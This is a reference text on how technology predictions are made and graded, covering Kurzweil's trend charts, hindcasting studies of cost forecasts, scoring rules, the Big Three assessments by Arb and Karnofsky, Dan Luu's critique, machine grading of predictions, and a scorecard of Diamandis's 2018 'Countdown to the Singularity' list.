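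Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed. The compressed human genome holds about 50 million bytes, far too little to specify every connection separately, so he concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a benchmark problem in production planning that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

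The genome argument limits the length of the brain's recipe, but a short recipe can be very hard to work out from the finished product, and the brain also develops using information from the body and the outside world that the genome leaves out. The planning example is real progress, but on a problem that mathematicians had already defined exactly, so researchers could measure each improvement. Nobody in 2011 could define the software for general intelligence that exactly.

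AI companies have since made most of their progress by training large neural networks on text and other data, with little help from brain scans. This weakens Allen's case to the extent that it depended on brain science being slow. Much of the progress also did not follow the route on which Kurzweil based his timetable. He deserves some credit, since his 2001 essay mentions training neural networks and letting computers read the world's literature, although he considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario".

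### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil also claims that "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, have come faster and faster since life began, and that their rate now doubles about every ten years. To support this, he plotted milestones from 15 published lists in his 2005 book, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that runs from the origin of life, with gaps of billions of years, to the personal computer, with gaps of a decade or so.

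Kurzweil used 15 lists so that nobody could say he had picked the milestones himself. But the physicist Theodore Modis, who had gathered many of the lists for his own 2002 study, did not think they supported a singularity. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he questioned the quality and independence of the data and argued that an S-curve fits them too. The early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, and the two separate clearly only near the S-curve's midpoint. In Modis's fit, the rate of change was near its peak around the end of the twentieth century and would then decline.

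Other critics, including Myers, objected that people remember recent history in more detail. A list-maker may treat the whole development of stone tools as one milestone but count the telephone, the computer and the personal computer separately. This alone can produce the straight line. Suppose a list-maker picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago because each seems about as prominent as the last. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever the events were.

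The line also points to the present whenever it is drawn. A compiler who followed the same habit in 1900 would have found change accelerating towards a climax in about 1900. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this point in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Agreement among many lists doesn't make the trend more credible if their compilers share the habit, and most of the compilers were telling the story of how modern people came to exist.

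The early part of the chart is harder to dismiss, since single-celled life existed for far longer than people have. But to show that the rate of change doubles every decade, Kurzweil would need a way to show that the personal computer and the first cells are events of the same size. His computing chart doesn't have this problem, because anyone can measure calculations per dollar. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he was choosing points to fit his curves, Kurzweil replied that more data only made the trends clearer, and asked whether anyone really believed that a calculating device of 1901 had better price-performance than a machine of 2001. That is a good answer for computing, but milestones have no comparable unit of measurement.

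### Tests on past data

Researchers can test extrapolation by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then comparing it with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

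They compared six proposed laws of progress. The two most important were a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good, because the two make nearly the same prediction when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for most of the technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Checking one against the other therefore gives a forecaster little independent evidence.

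Nagy and colleagues found that forecasts get steadily worse the further ahead they reach. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows by about 0.025 for each additional year. Using data to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

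Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked for a formula that would give the size of the error in advance. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They estimated each trend from only five yearly changes, extended it by up to 20 years, and so produced 6,391 forecasts. If the shocks are independent, the expected error is

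mean squared error = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Here *τ* is the forecast horizon in years, *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and error is measured in units of the technology's usual yearly shock. The first term in the second bracket comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in estimating the trend, which grows with the square of the horizon. With *m* = 5, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 1.5 shocks after one year, 7.7 after ten years and 14 after twenty. With *m* = 16, it is about 7 after twenty years.

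The real squared errors were about twice as large as this, because a good or bad year for a technology tends to be followed by another of the same kind. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a single correction for all technologies, the formula matched the errors well at almost every horizon. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there were fewer data.

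Dividing the error in cost by the yearly trend gives a rough estimate of how far off the date would be, which is more useful for a list of breakthroughs. With 16 yearly changes, a horizon of twenty years and the larger errors that Farmer and Lafond observed, the typical error is about five years for transistors and fifteen for solar panels. Transistors have bigger yearly shocks, but their costs fall five times as fast, so the same error in cost shifts the date by less. Extrapolation therefore works best for the kind of technology that Kurzweil started from.

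Both tests favor extrapolation more than a list of breakthroughs would. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excluded any technology that failed before reaching the market. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. Their results therefore leave out the large error someone would have made by extending an early fall in nuclear costs. All the forecasts also concern the prices of things that already exist. They show that a solar panel's cost is fairly predictable, but this does little to help predict when the first household robot will arrive.

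### Smooth curves made of jumps

A cost curve averaged over an industry can look smooth even if the best product improves in sudden steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined this in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, using about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they defined the frontier as roughly the level that the best 1% of products reach, and counted an advance when it rose by at least 26% between observations.

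In a close study of 29 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 49 of 63 episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total gain. The share of single-year episodes stayed between 72% and 83% when they varied the threshold for an "advance" widely, even though a high threshold tends to pick out jumps.

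They then tried to predict which of 204 capabilities would advance in a given year. One model used only the frontier's recent movement, its level and the time since its last advance. A second model added twenty indicators about the products on sale and the competition between manufacturers. Each forecast used only earlier data. The added indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years.

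The history-only model was not very good either, as its probabilities were no more accurate overall than a constant forecast. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.098, where lower is better. Advances happened in about 11% of cases, and forecasting 11% every time would have scored 0.0975. History may still have helped to rank the capabilities.

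This is consistent with the results on costs, because M'Hamdi and Jeong predicted the year of a jump in the best components, while the earlier studies predicted average costs over longer periods. A trend can be a fair guide to the decade in which a threshold will be crossed but a very poor guide to the year, which lists of breakthroughs nearly always give.

### Roadmaps that help to fulfil themselves

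Chipmakers planned their research and development cycles around Moore's law, according to *The real cost of sequencing*, a genetics paper that uses computing as a comparison. From the 1990s until 2016, they also published shared roadmaps that set out, up to fifteen years ahead, what each generation of chips would require.

The roadmaps solved a coordination problem. A new generation of chips needs new circuit-printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, testing equipment and designs, all from different companies. A company that finishes its part two years early has spent money on something nobody can use yet, and one that finishes late loses its customers. A published date lets them all aim at the same year. The roadmaps also marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers and funders could see where the schedule was most likely to fail. Publishing a date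 also gave manufacturers a reason to beat it, and in the late 1990s new generations arrived about every two years instead of the three the roadmap had allowed.

Kurzweil knew of this explanation. His essay quotes Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", but Kurzweil preferred to see it as one case of a general law of evolution. Evidence from other industries partly supports him. Nagy and colleagues found that costs also fell exponentially for products that had nothing like the chip industry's roadmaps, though mostly much more slowly. Coordination may therefore explain some of the speed and regularity of progress in chips, even if it doesn't explain why costs fall at all.

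A roadmap's dates also depend on funding and physical limits. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so keeping to the schedule becomes more expensive. By the mid-2010s Intel was taking about two and a half years per chip generation. Roadmaps work only where many companies already sell a product and agree on the next step. Flying cars and treatments for ageing have no such industry, so dates for them aren't backed by the same kind of commitment.

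### Dates from judgement, and what a median hides

For most entries on a list, the compiler, or an expert the compiler trusts, imagines the remaining work and names a year. They have no trend to extrapolate. For example, nobody has a measure that is known to reach a particular value when people can upload their minds.

Experts know things that a curve leaves out, such as a technical obstacle or a planned factory. But Farmer and Lafond warn that experts often rely on the same information, follow one another, or have a stake in the answer. They note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of roughly three. Forecasters may also favour dates within their own lifetimes, a suspected tendency known as the Maes–Garreau law.

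Combining several experts' dates reduces the influence of any one person. Compilers usually take the median because, unlike the average, it can be calculated even when some people answer "never". But the median can describe a group very badly. If five of ten experts predict a breakthrough in 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033 and 2035, three say 2080, 2090 and 2100, and two say "never", the median is halfway between 2035 and 2080, or about 2058, a date that none of them gave. Losing one expert can also move the median by more than twenty years. It falls to 2035 if one of the two who said "never" leaves the panel, and rises to 2080 if one of the five who gave the earliest dates leaves instead.

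A median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. Ten people who all say "2050, give or take two years" produce the same median as ten who all say "2050, but it could be 2030 or 2150". Someone deciding whether to train for a career or build a factory would want to plan very differently in the two cases.

A median date usually means that the development has about an even chance of happening by then. If a panel's medians are well calibrated, about half of the developments will arrive after their listed dates, and a reader who treats those dates as deadlines will count them as failed predictions.

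## How is a prediction scored once its date has passed?

Once a predicted date has passed, a grader has to decide, before looking up any facts, which sentences to grade and what would make them true. These choices can change the hit rate as much as the facts do.

In 2022, Arb, a small research firm, graded the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judged the predictions neither great nor terrible. The grading was unusually open because the firm published its spreadsheets, which show how the graders treated each sentence.

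### Turning a text into a list of claims

A grader starts by finding the predictions. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the firm's team gathered 475 files, about a third of the three authors' non-fiction. They then looked for predictions by reading and by searching for patterns in the wording. They left out the fiction that had made the authors famous.

Many sentences contain several predictions. In his 1986 book *July 20, 2019*, Clarke wrote that by 2019 robots would be working as undersea explorers, heavy-construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear power plant inspectors, cybernetic companions and astronauts. Arb graded at least five of these jobs separately, and marked four right and the companions wrong, a hit rate of 80% on those five. A grader who treats the sentence as one prediction, true only if every part is true, would record a single failure.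 Splitting the sentence gives Clarke credit for what he got right, but it also gives a writer of long lists more weight than a writer who makes one bold claim. The five predictions also aren't independent, because robots good enough for one of these jobs are more likely to be good enough for the others.

The grader also has to decide which statements are too vague to keep. Clarke remarked in the same book that, with the military paying for robots, people should start worrying about "a higher level of values". The graders marked this as right but noted that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". In *Profiles of the Future* he wrote that we "may one day have machines" that organize solid matter from the atoms upwards. The graders counted this as a correct prediction of 3D printing, but no outcome could have made a sentence with "may" false, and ordinary 3D printers melt or harden material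 in layers rather than placing individual atoms.

Most of the three authors' predictions had no clear date. The graders generally gave an undated prediction the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. The spreadsheet therefore gives several undated statements in *Profiles of the Future* a deadline of 1997, including Clarke's statement that the time "will certainly come" when surgeons operate on patients a world away. Without such a rule, the graders would have had to discard most of the predictions, but a hit rate that includes these entries is poor evidence about anyone's ability to choose dates.

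### Deciding what would make it true

Arb marks the prediction about surgeons as wrong because remote surgery is "rare and dodgy". In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg, so a grader who wanted only a demonstration and ignored the invented deadline would mark Clarke right. However, Clarke also expected every hospital to be able to call on the best specialists this way, which would require hospitals to adopt remote surgery widely. The "cybernetic companions" raise a similar problem. The grader rejected them with a link to the history of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony put on sale in 1999, and evidently decided that a robot pet was not enough.

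With old predictions, the grader usually knows roughly what happened before setting the criterion, and may come to favour whichever reading gives the expected verdict. One precaution is to have one person write the criteria and another look up the facts. Another is to ask readers for corrections, and the firm offered them $5 for every cell they persuaded it to change. One reader challenged the grade for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The graders had marked it correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. The reader replied that Heinlein meant central control and was wrong, and the data collector changed the grade to "ambiguous".

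The choice of raters also matters. Specialists know whether a technology works but may have a stake in the answer, while volunteers may share the forecaster's enthusiasm. If volunteers choose which predictions to rate, some predictions may get harsher raters than others. It is safer to have the same people rate every prediction independently and to report how often they disagree.

Finally, the grader must decide how to score predictions that come true late, early or only in part. Strict scoring requires every part of a prediction to be true by its date, while lenient scoring gives credit for partial or late fulfilment. Someone who planned a factory around the date needs the strict score, but the lenient score is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the forecaster foresaw the right technologies. For early arrivals the wording matters, since a development that arrives in 2005 satisfies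 a prediction for "by 2020" but not one for "in 2020".

### One invented prediction under different rules

Suppose that in 2000 a futurist predicts "a home machine that folds laundry" for 2020. A company demonstrates one in a real home in 2019 and puts it on sale in 2024, but few people ever buy it. Whether the prediction counts as correct depends on which of several common scoring rules is used.

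A time-window rule accepts a prediction if the event happens within a fixed share of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. The horizon here is twenty years, so a window of ±30% allows six years each way, from 2014 to 2026. The demonstration and the launch both fall inside the window, but wide adoption never happens, so the grader still has to choose which event counts. The window also widens with the horizon, so a prediction made fifty years ahead gets fifteen years on each side. This makes sense because errors grow with the horizon, but a thirty-year window is much easier to hit.

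A technology-readiness rule scores a prediction by how mature the technology was on the predicted date. NASA's scale, which many agencies and companies have adopted, has nine levels, from basic principles at level 1 to a system proven in actual use at level 9. A prototype that works in its intended setting is at about level 7, so the laundry machine passes if the threshold is 7 but not if it is 9. Sales count only as evidence that the machine works.

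Each panel member rates the prediction on a five-point scale as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Suppose that five raters answer "true", "weakly true", "weakly true", "weakly false" and "false". With ratings numbered from 1 for true to 5 for false, the mean is 2.8, close to "undecidable", but the median is 2, "weakly true". Three of the five raters lean towards true, although only one chose "true". A study could report any of these figures.

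Arb scored predictions 2 if they were unambiguously right, 1 if they were ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if they were unambiguously wrong. The laundry machine prediction would probably get a 1. The grader can then give it half credit, count it as a miss or leave it out of the total.

| Rule | What the grader finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ±30% window, demonstration | 2019 is inside 2014–2026 | pass |
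| ±30% window, on sale | 2024 is inside 2014–2026 | pass |
| ±30% window, wide adoption | never happened | fail |
| Readiness level 7 by 2020 | prototype worked in a home in 2019 | pass |
| Readiness level 9 by 2020 | no proven product in use | fail |
| Five-point panel, median | "weakly true" | pass only under lenient scoring |
| 0/1/2 scale | 1 | half credit, miss or left out |
| On sale by 2020, strictly | launched in 2024 | fail |

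### What a probability adds

If the futurist had also stated a probability, the grader could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The grader would still have to use one of the other rules to decide whether the forecast passed. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it passes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails. The laundry forecast could therefore get a nearly perfect score or a terrible one depending on which rule the grader chose, and the futurist may never have known about that choice.

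A grader's strictness can also change how a forecaster's whole record looks. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 90% and a lenient grader counts nine of them as correct. The average Brier score is 0.09, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. If a stricter grader rejects three of those nine, the average rises to 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering "50%" every time.

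When the criterion is clear, forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance. Announcing 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while announcing 90% to sound impressive gives a worse score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Statisticians call this kind of rule a proper scoring rule. A plain hit rate isn't one, because it doesn't take confidence into account.

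A grader can't reliably supply probabilities that a writer left out. Alvin Toffler asked readers of *Future Shock* (1970) to read every "will" as though "probably" came before it, but "probably" could mean 55% or 95%. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for predictions like Asimov's but thinks subjective marks can still be informative.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

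Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far his employer could rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found a few systematic evaluations of old forecasts, including studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti, and he commissioned a new one. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* (2019), he concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from these evaluations, and gives seven reasons.

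Vagueness is the reason he illustrates most fully. Several of his examples date from 1964 and match items in Gordon and Helmer's Delphi study. One predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the prediction could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

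He contrasts these with forecasts that a grader can judge, such as a 1972 prediction that the carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The grader still has to choose a tolerance. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% too high. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast rise was roughly a quarter too large. A grader would probably call the forecast a success when judging the level, but might not when judging the rise.

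Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The graders in the study Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. This gets worse with time, because agencies stop collecting some statistics and redefine others.

His third reason is that forecasters rarely state how confident they are, so a grader can't check their calibration. Albright's study judged about 45% of the forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* accurate, and Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagree about the book for this reason. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90–95% confident in their forecasts and therefore grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

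Most old exercises also lack a baseline, a simple forecast to compare against. A futurist who gets 70 of 100 predictions right has shown skill if extending existing trends would have got 30 right, but not if it would have got 75. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built a baseline into his studies of political forecasting by giving every question a complete set of answers. When he asked whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. Nobody can calculate those odds for "flying cars by 2020", because the prediction has no fixed set of alternatives.

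Muehlhauser's next reason is that the organizers of the exercises seldom had a definite plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Another is that few studies were designed to separate the effect of a forecasting method from the effects of the people who used it or the questions they chose. If engineers using one method do better than economists using another, the difference could come from the method, the training or the subject.

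Even good studies may not apply to the forecasts a reader cares about. Tetlock's questions had horizons of up to 25 years, but most of the "long-term" forecasts he could score when he published his results in 2005 covered only three to five years. People often cite this work to show that accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he expected.

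The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem than vague or uncheckable forecasts. If a grader discards those forecasts, the rest may still form a useful sample, though a smaller and less representative one. Without a baseline, even a perfectly graded sample can't show whether the forecasters had any skill.

### A "fine" record or a poor one

Two assessments from 2022 show how widely careful readers can disagree. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned one of them, the study of the Big Three. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply, which he takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, was to ask how well past thinkers had predicted the future. Karnofsky wanted to study people who had thought about technology but were not famous for being right, so he searched for a phrase he half-remembered,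 "the Big Three of science fiction", and used the names that came up.

Karnofsky counted only predictions with horizons of thirty years or more and left ambiguous ones out of his percentages. The table shows his figures and how they change if ambiguous predictions count as misses. "Difficult" predictions are those that the graders scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for how far they departed from the conventional wisdom of the time.

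| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous | Ambiguous counted as misses | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky the most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less striking and thought Heinlein looked unserious. Many of Heinlein's hits were hard to interpret or obvious, such as the absence of time travel. Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", meaning mediocre but far from hopeless.

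He concluded from this that recent forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, deserve to be taken seriously even if they are no better than Asimov's, or perhaps Heinlein's. The Big Three had guessed casually, while the AI forecasts draw on surveys, long reports and training in calibration, which he expects to help.

Karnofsky admits that he has no numerical standard for "fine". How good a hit rate near 50% is depends on how hard the predictions were, since an arbitrary list of imaginable inventions would probably do much worse and a list of safe continuations would do better. The difficulty ratings are meant to help with this, but they are also judgements. Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere and do business from Tahiti or Bali. The rating for this prediction moved from "difficult" to average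 after Karnofsky drafted his article, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change. Some subsets are also tiny. Asimov's best figure, 83% for difficult, dated predictions about technology alone, comes from five right and one wrong, with four ambiguous ones left out. Karnofsky's choice of writers may also favour good forecasters, if those whose predictions soon looked ridiculous were less likely to stay famous.

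The programmer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those with enough old predictions. He read each prediction literally, so every part of a prediction containing "and" had to be true, and near misses counted as wrong. He excluded statements that something "may" happen. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10% (8 of 79) on the opening parts of *Futurewise* (1998). Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were mostly too vague to score. Luu could judge only a few predictions by Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill, and he found none that was correct.

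Since nobody on the list had done well, Luu added people he remembered as having been right. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 for predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, or 7 to 8 if Luu gave credit for being roughly right. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims. Microsoft executives' internal memos from the 1990s had no clear timescales to score, but Luu thought their picture of the internet's future was remarkably accurate.

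Luu concluded that the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood superficially, and seldom examined their mistakes. The better ones mostly knew their field in detail. His evidence about the poor forecasters is stronger, because he took those futurists from somebody else's list. He chose the successful forecasters from memory after knowing how things had turned out, and he acknowledges that this could introduce bias.

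Luu also objected to Karnofsky's leaving near misses out of the total, and argued that many of the "correct" entries were not predictions at all. In one, Asimov only asks a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Others only say that an existing problem will grow. Luu therefore thought it misleading to compare these hit rates with those of forecasters who make precise claims. He also doubted that the extra work on AI forecasts had made them much more reliable. In one report that Karnofsky used, the estimated probability of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, and Luu regarded the figure chosen for that price drop as a guess.

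Karnofsky's article predates Luu's work, but its emphasis on difficulty suggests an objection to Luu's strict count. Such a count gives a bold prediction that comes true two years late the same zero as one that was never possible. Luu's marking is also questionable. He left out Dixon's prediction that mainstream television would lose prime-time viewers, considering it too obvious, and leaving out correct predictions lowers the hit rate. He marked Dixon wrong for predicting "thousands" of amateur internet broadcasters because there turned out to be far more, but marked him right for predicting that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, although they did so much earlier. He also had no second grader.

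How ambiguous predictions are scored explains only a little of the gap between Luu's and Karnofsky's assessments. Counting every ambiguous prediction as a miss lowers the Big Three's combined hit rate from 44% to 37%, still several times what Luu found for Kaku or Dixon. The rest of the gap must come from whom Luu and Karnofsky chose to assess, which statements they accepted as predictions and how literally they read them. They would have to grade the same statements to separate these causes. Luu's rule is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a date in a list, because it gives weight to the date and the details. Karnofsky's figures are better evidence that people can sometimes foresee the general direction of technology decades ahead.

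### Grading by machine

A language model could grade many more writers than a small team can and apply the same written rule to each. In 2025 Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organization Sage tested this on a newspaper article by Asimov that the human team had already graded. He asked OpenAI's models to extract the predictions about technology and grade them on the same 0/1/2 scale.

The extraction results were inconsistent at first. GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 12 to 17. In the run Spicer reports as representative, the human list had 14 predictions and the model's had 15. Ten predictions appeared in both lists, and seven of those received the same score. The model missed two predictions about fertility and two about space. Spicer suspects that it left out the fertility predictions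 as unrelated to technology and merged the space predictions with similar ones.

Seven matching scores out of ten is promising but very uncertain evidence. If the ten were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The model also missed four of the 14 human entries, so the complete procedure reproduced only half of them. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to the human ones, so an article he hadn't used for these adjustments would have been a fairer test. Readers also dispute some of the human scores, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce any mistakes in them.

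The possible time savings are also limited. Spicer estimates that the original project took about eight person-weeks. Five of those went on collecting the texts, which he didn't try to automate. He thinks better instructions and more examples could raise agreement on scores to about 90%, but he is unsure whether a model would do as well on texts that only imply their predictions.

If grading took less work, it would also be easier to grade only one's opponents. When Sage asked readers for suggestions in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one admitted being tempted to name the AI critic Gary Marcus just because they disagreed with him about AI progress and he would probably look bad. The same reader said they would never cite a cherry-picked result to a policymaker. Even if a model can grade every prediction by the same rule, somebody still has to choose whose predictions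 it grades.

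## How has the 2018 list "Countdown to the Singularity" fared so far?

Diamandis refers to fifty predictions, but the members' document from Abundance 360 contains 49. Of these, 26 are predicted for 2018 to 2026. The online version confirms the dates of nine of the 26, and the other 17 are dated by the group in which they appear. Where the versions differ, the grades below are based on the members' wording, which is usually easier to satisfy.

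The grades are this reference's own. They follow three rules:

- **Strict score:** 1 if every part was true by 31 December of the named year, otherwise 0.
- **Lenient score:** 1 if the prediction had come true on a generous reading by early December 2026, however late. An entry gets ½ if a substantial part has come true, for example if people use the technology regularly but in fewer places than Diamandis predicted.
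- **No score:** if the wording gives no way to tell a hit from a miss.

For some entries, the latest full-year figures are from 2024 or 2025. If one of these entries scores 0 on the lenient rule, the gap is too wide for another year to have closed it. The 2026 entries have a few weeks left, but none is close to coming true. Their third column is blank because it would repeat the fourth.

| Prediction (shortened) | Date | By the end of that year | By December 2026 | Strict | Lenient |
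|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody announces quantum supremacy | 2018 | No announcement | Google announced it in October 2019 | 0 | 1 |
| Voice assistants handle emotion; screaming at Alexa is acceptable | 2018 | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | – | – |
| 5G gives phones 10–100 gigabits per second worldwide | 2020 | Averages around 0.4 gigabits in the fastest countries | Typical speeds still far below 10 gigabits | 0 | 0 |
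| Most US health care uses AI for diagnosis and treatment advice | 2020 | Limited use | Most doctors use some AI, largely for paperwork | 0 | ½ |
| Flying cars operate in a few cities | 2020 | Test flights only | Trial passenger flights in two Chinese cities | 0 | ½ |
| A quantum processor finds new catalysts | 2020 | Small test calculations | No established case | 0 | 0 |
| 3D printers can print clothes and snap-together building modules | 2022 | Yes, and before 2018 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
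| People can legally travel in autonomous cars all over the US | 2022 | Driverless taxis in parts of a few cities | Waymo open to the public in 14 cities | 0 | ½ |
| All children's toys use machine learning | 2022 | A small minority | A small minority | 0 | 0 |
| Most middle-income homes have robots that read lips and gestures | 2022 | Mainly robot vacuum cleaners | Mainly robot vacuum cleaners | 0 | 0 |
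| Robots understand speech well enough to be receptionists and clerks | 2022 | Limited robots in some hotels and shops | Software can do it, mostly without a robot body | 0 | ½ |
| Private crews leave for the surface of Mars | 2024 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million drone flights a day | 2024 | Far fewer, on the available figures | No sign of 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Drones deliver to rooftops and robots carry parcels to the door | 2024 | Drone delivery in some towns | Both kinds of delivery exist, but rarely as a relay | 0 | ½ |
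| First one-cent contracts for solar and wind power | 2024 | Solar at 1.04 cents in 2021; wind dearer | Same result for solar | 0 | 1 |
| New solar and wind cheaper than new coal or gas across 90% of the world | 2024 | True of 91% of new renewable projects | Probably true on a generous reading | 0 | 1 |
| Half of new vehicles are electric | 2024 | Just over a fifth of cars | Half in China, far less worldwide | 0 | ½ |
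| China and India announce closure of hundreds of coal plants | 2024 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon emissions have unambiguously peaked | 2024 | No | Record in 2025, small fall projected for 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Most professional jobs require AI | 2024 | About one US worker in six used it | Some employers require it | 0 | ½ |
| Car ownership is dead and autonomous cars dominate the roads | 2026 | | No | 0 | 0 |
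| 100,000 people a day commute by air taxi in each of four cities | 2026 | | None | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical farming is viable in major megacities | 2026 | | Some farms sell salad and herbs; several large firms have failed | 0 | ½ |
| Atomically precise manufacturing at visible scale | 2026 | | Only tiny structures in laboratories | 0 | 0 |
| 8 billion people connected at over 500 megabits per second | 2026 | | About 6 billion online in 2025, mostly at lower speeds | 0 | 0 |
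| Virtual reality is ubiquitous and travel starts to decline | 2026 | | Neither | 0 | 0 |

The strict total is 1 out of 25 (4%). The lenient total is 8 out of 25 (32%), from four full marks and eight half marks. Counting the half marks as misses would lower the lenient total to 16%, and counting them as hits would raise it to 48%.

The one prediction that came true under the strict rule was already true when Diamandis published the list in 2018. The Chinese company WinSun had assembled ten small houses from 3D-printed parts in 2014, and designers had been printing clothes for several years. The other 24 predictions did not come fully true on time.

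The easiest entries to fulfill were those that required something to be done only once. Six of the 25 are like this: announcing quantum supremacy, finding a catalyst, printing clothes and modules, launching a crew to Mars, signing a one-cent contract, and demonstrating atomically precise manufacturing. Three of the six have come true under the lenient rule. Most of the other 19 require widespread use, and only one of the 19, on the cost of new power stations, gets a full mark under the same rule.

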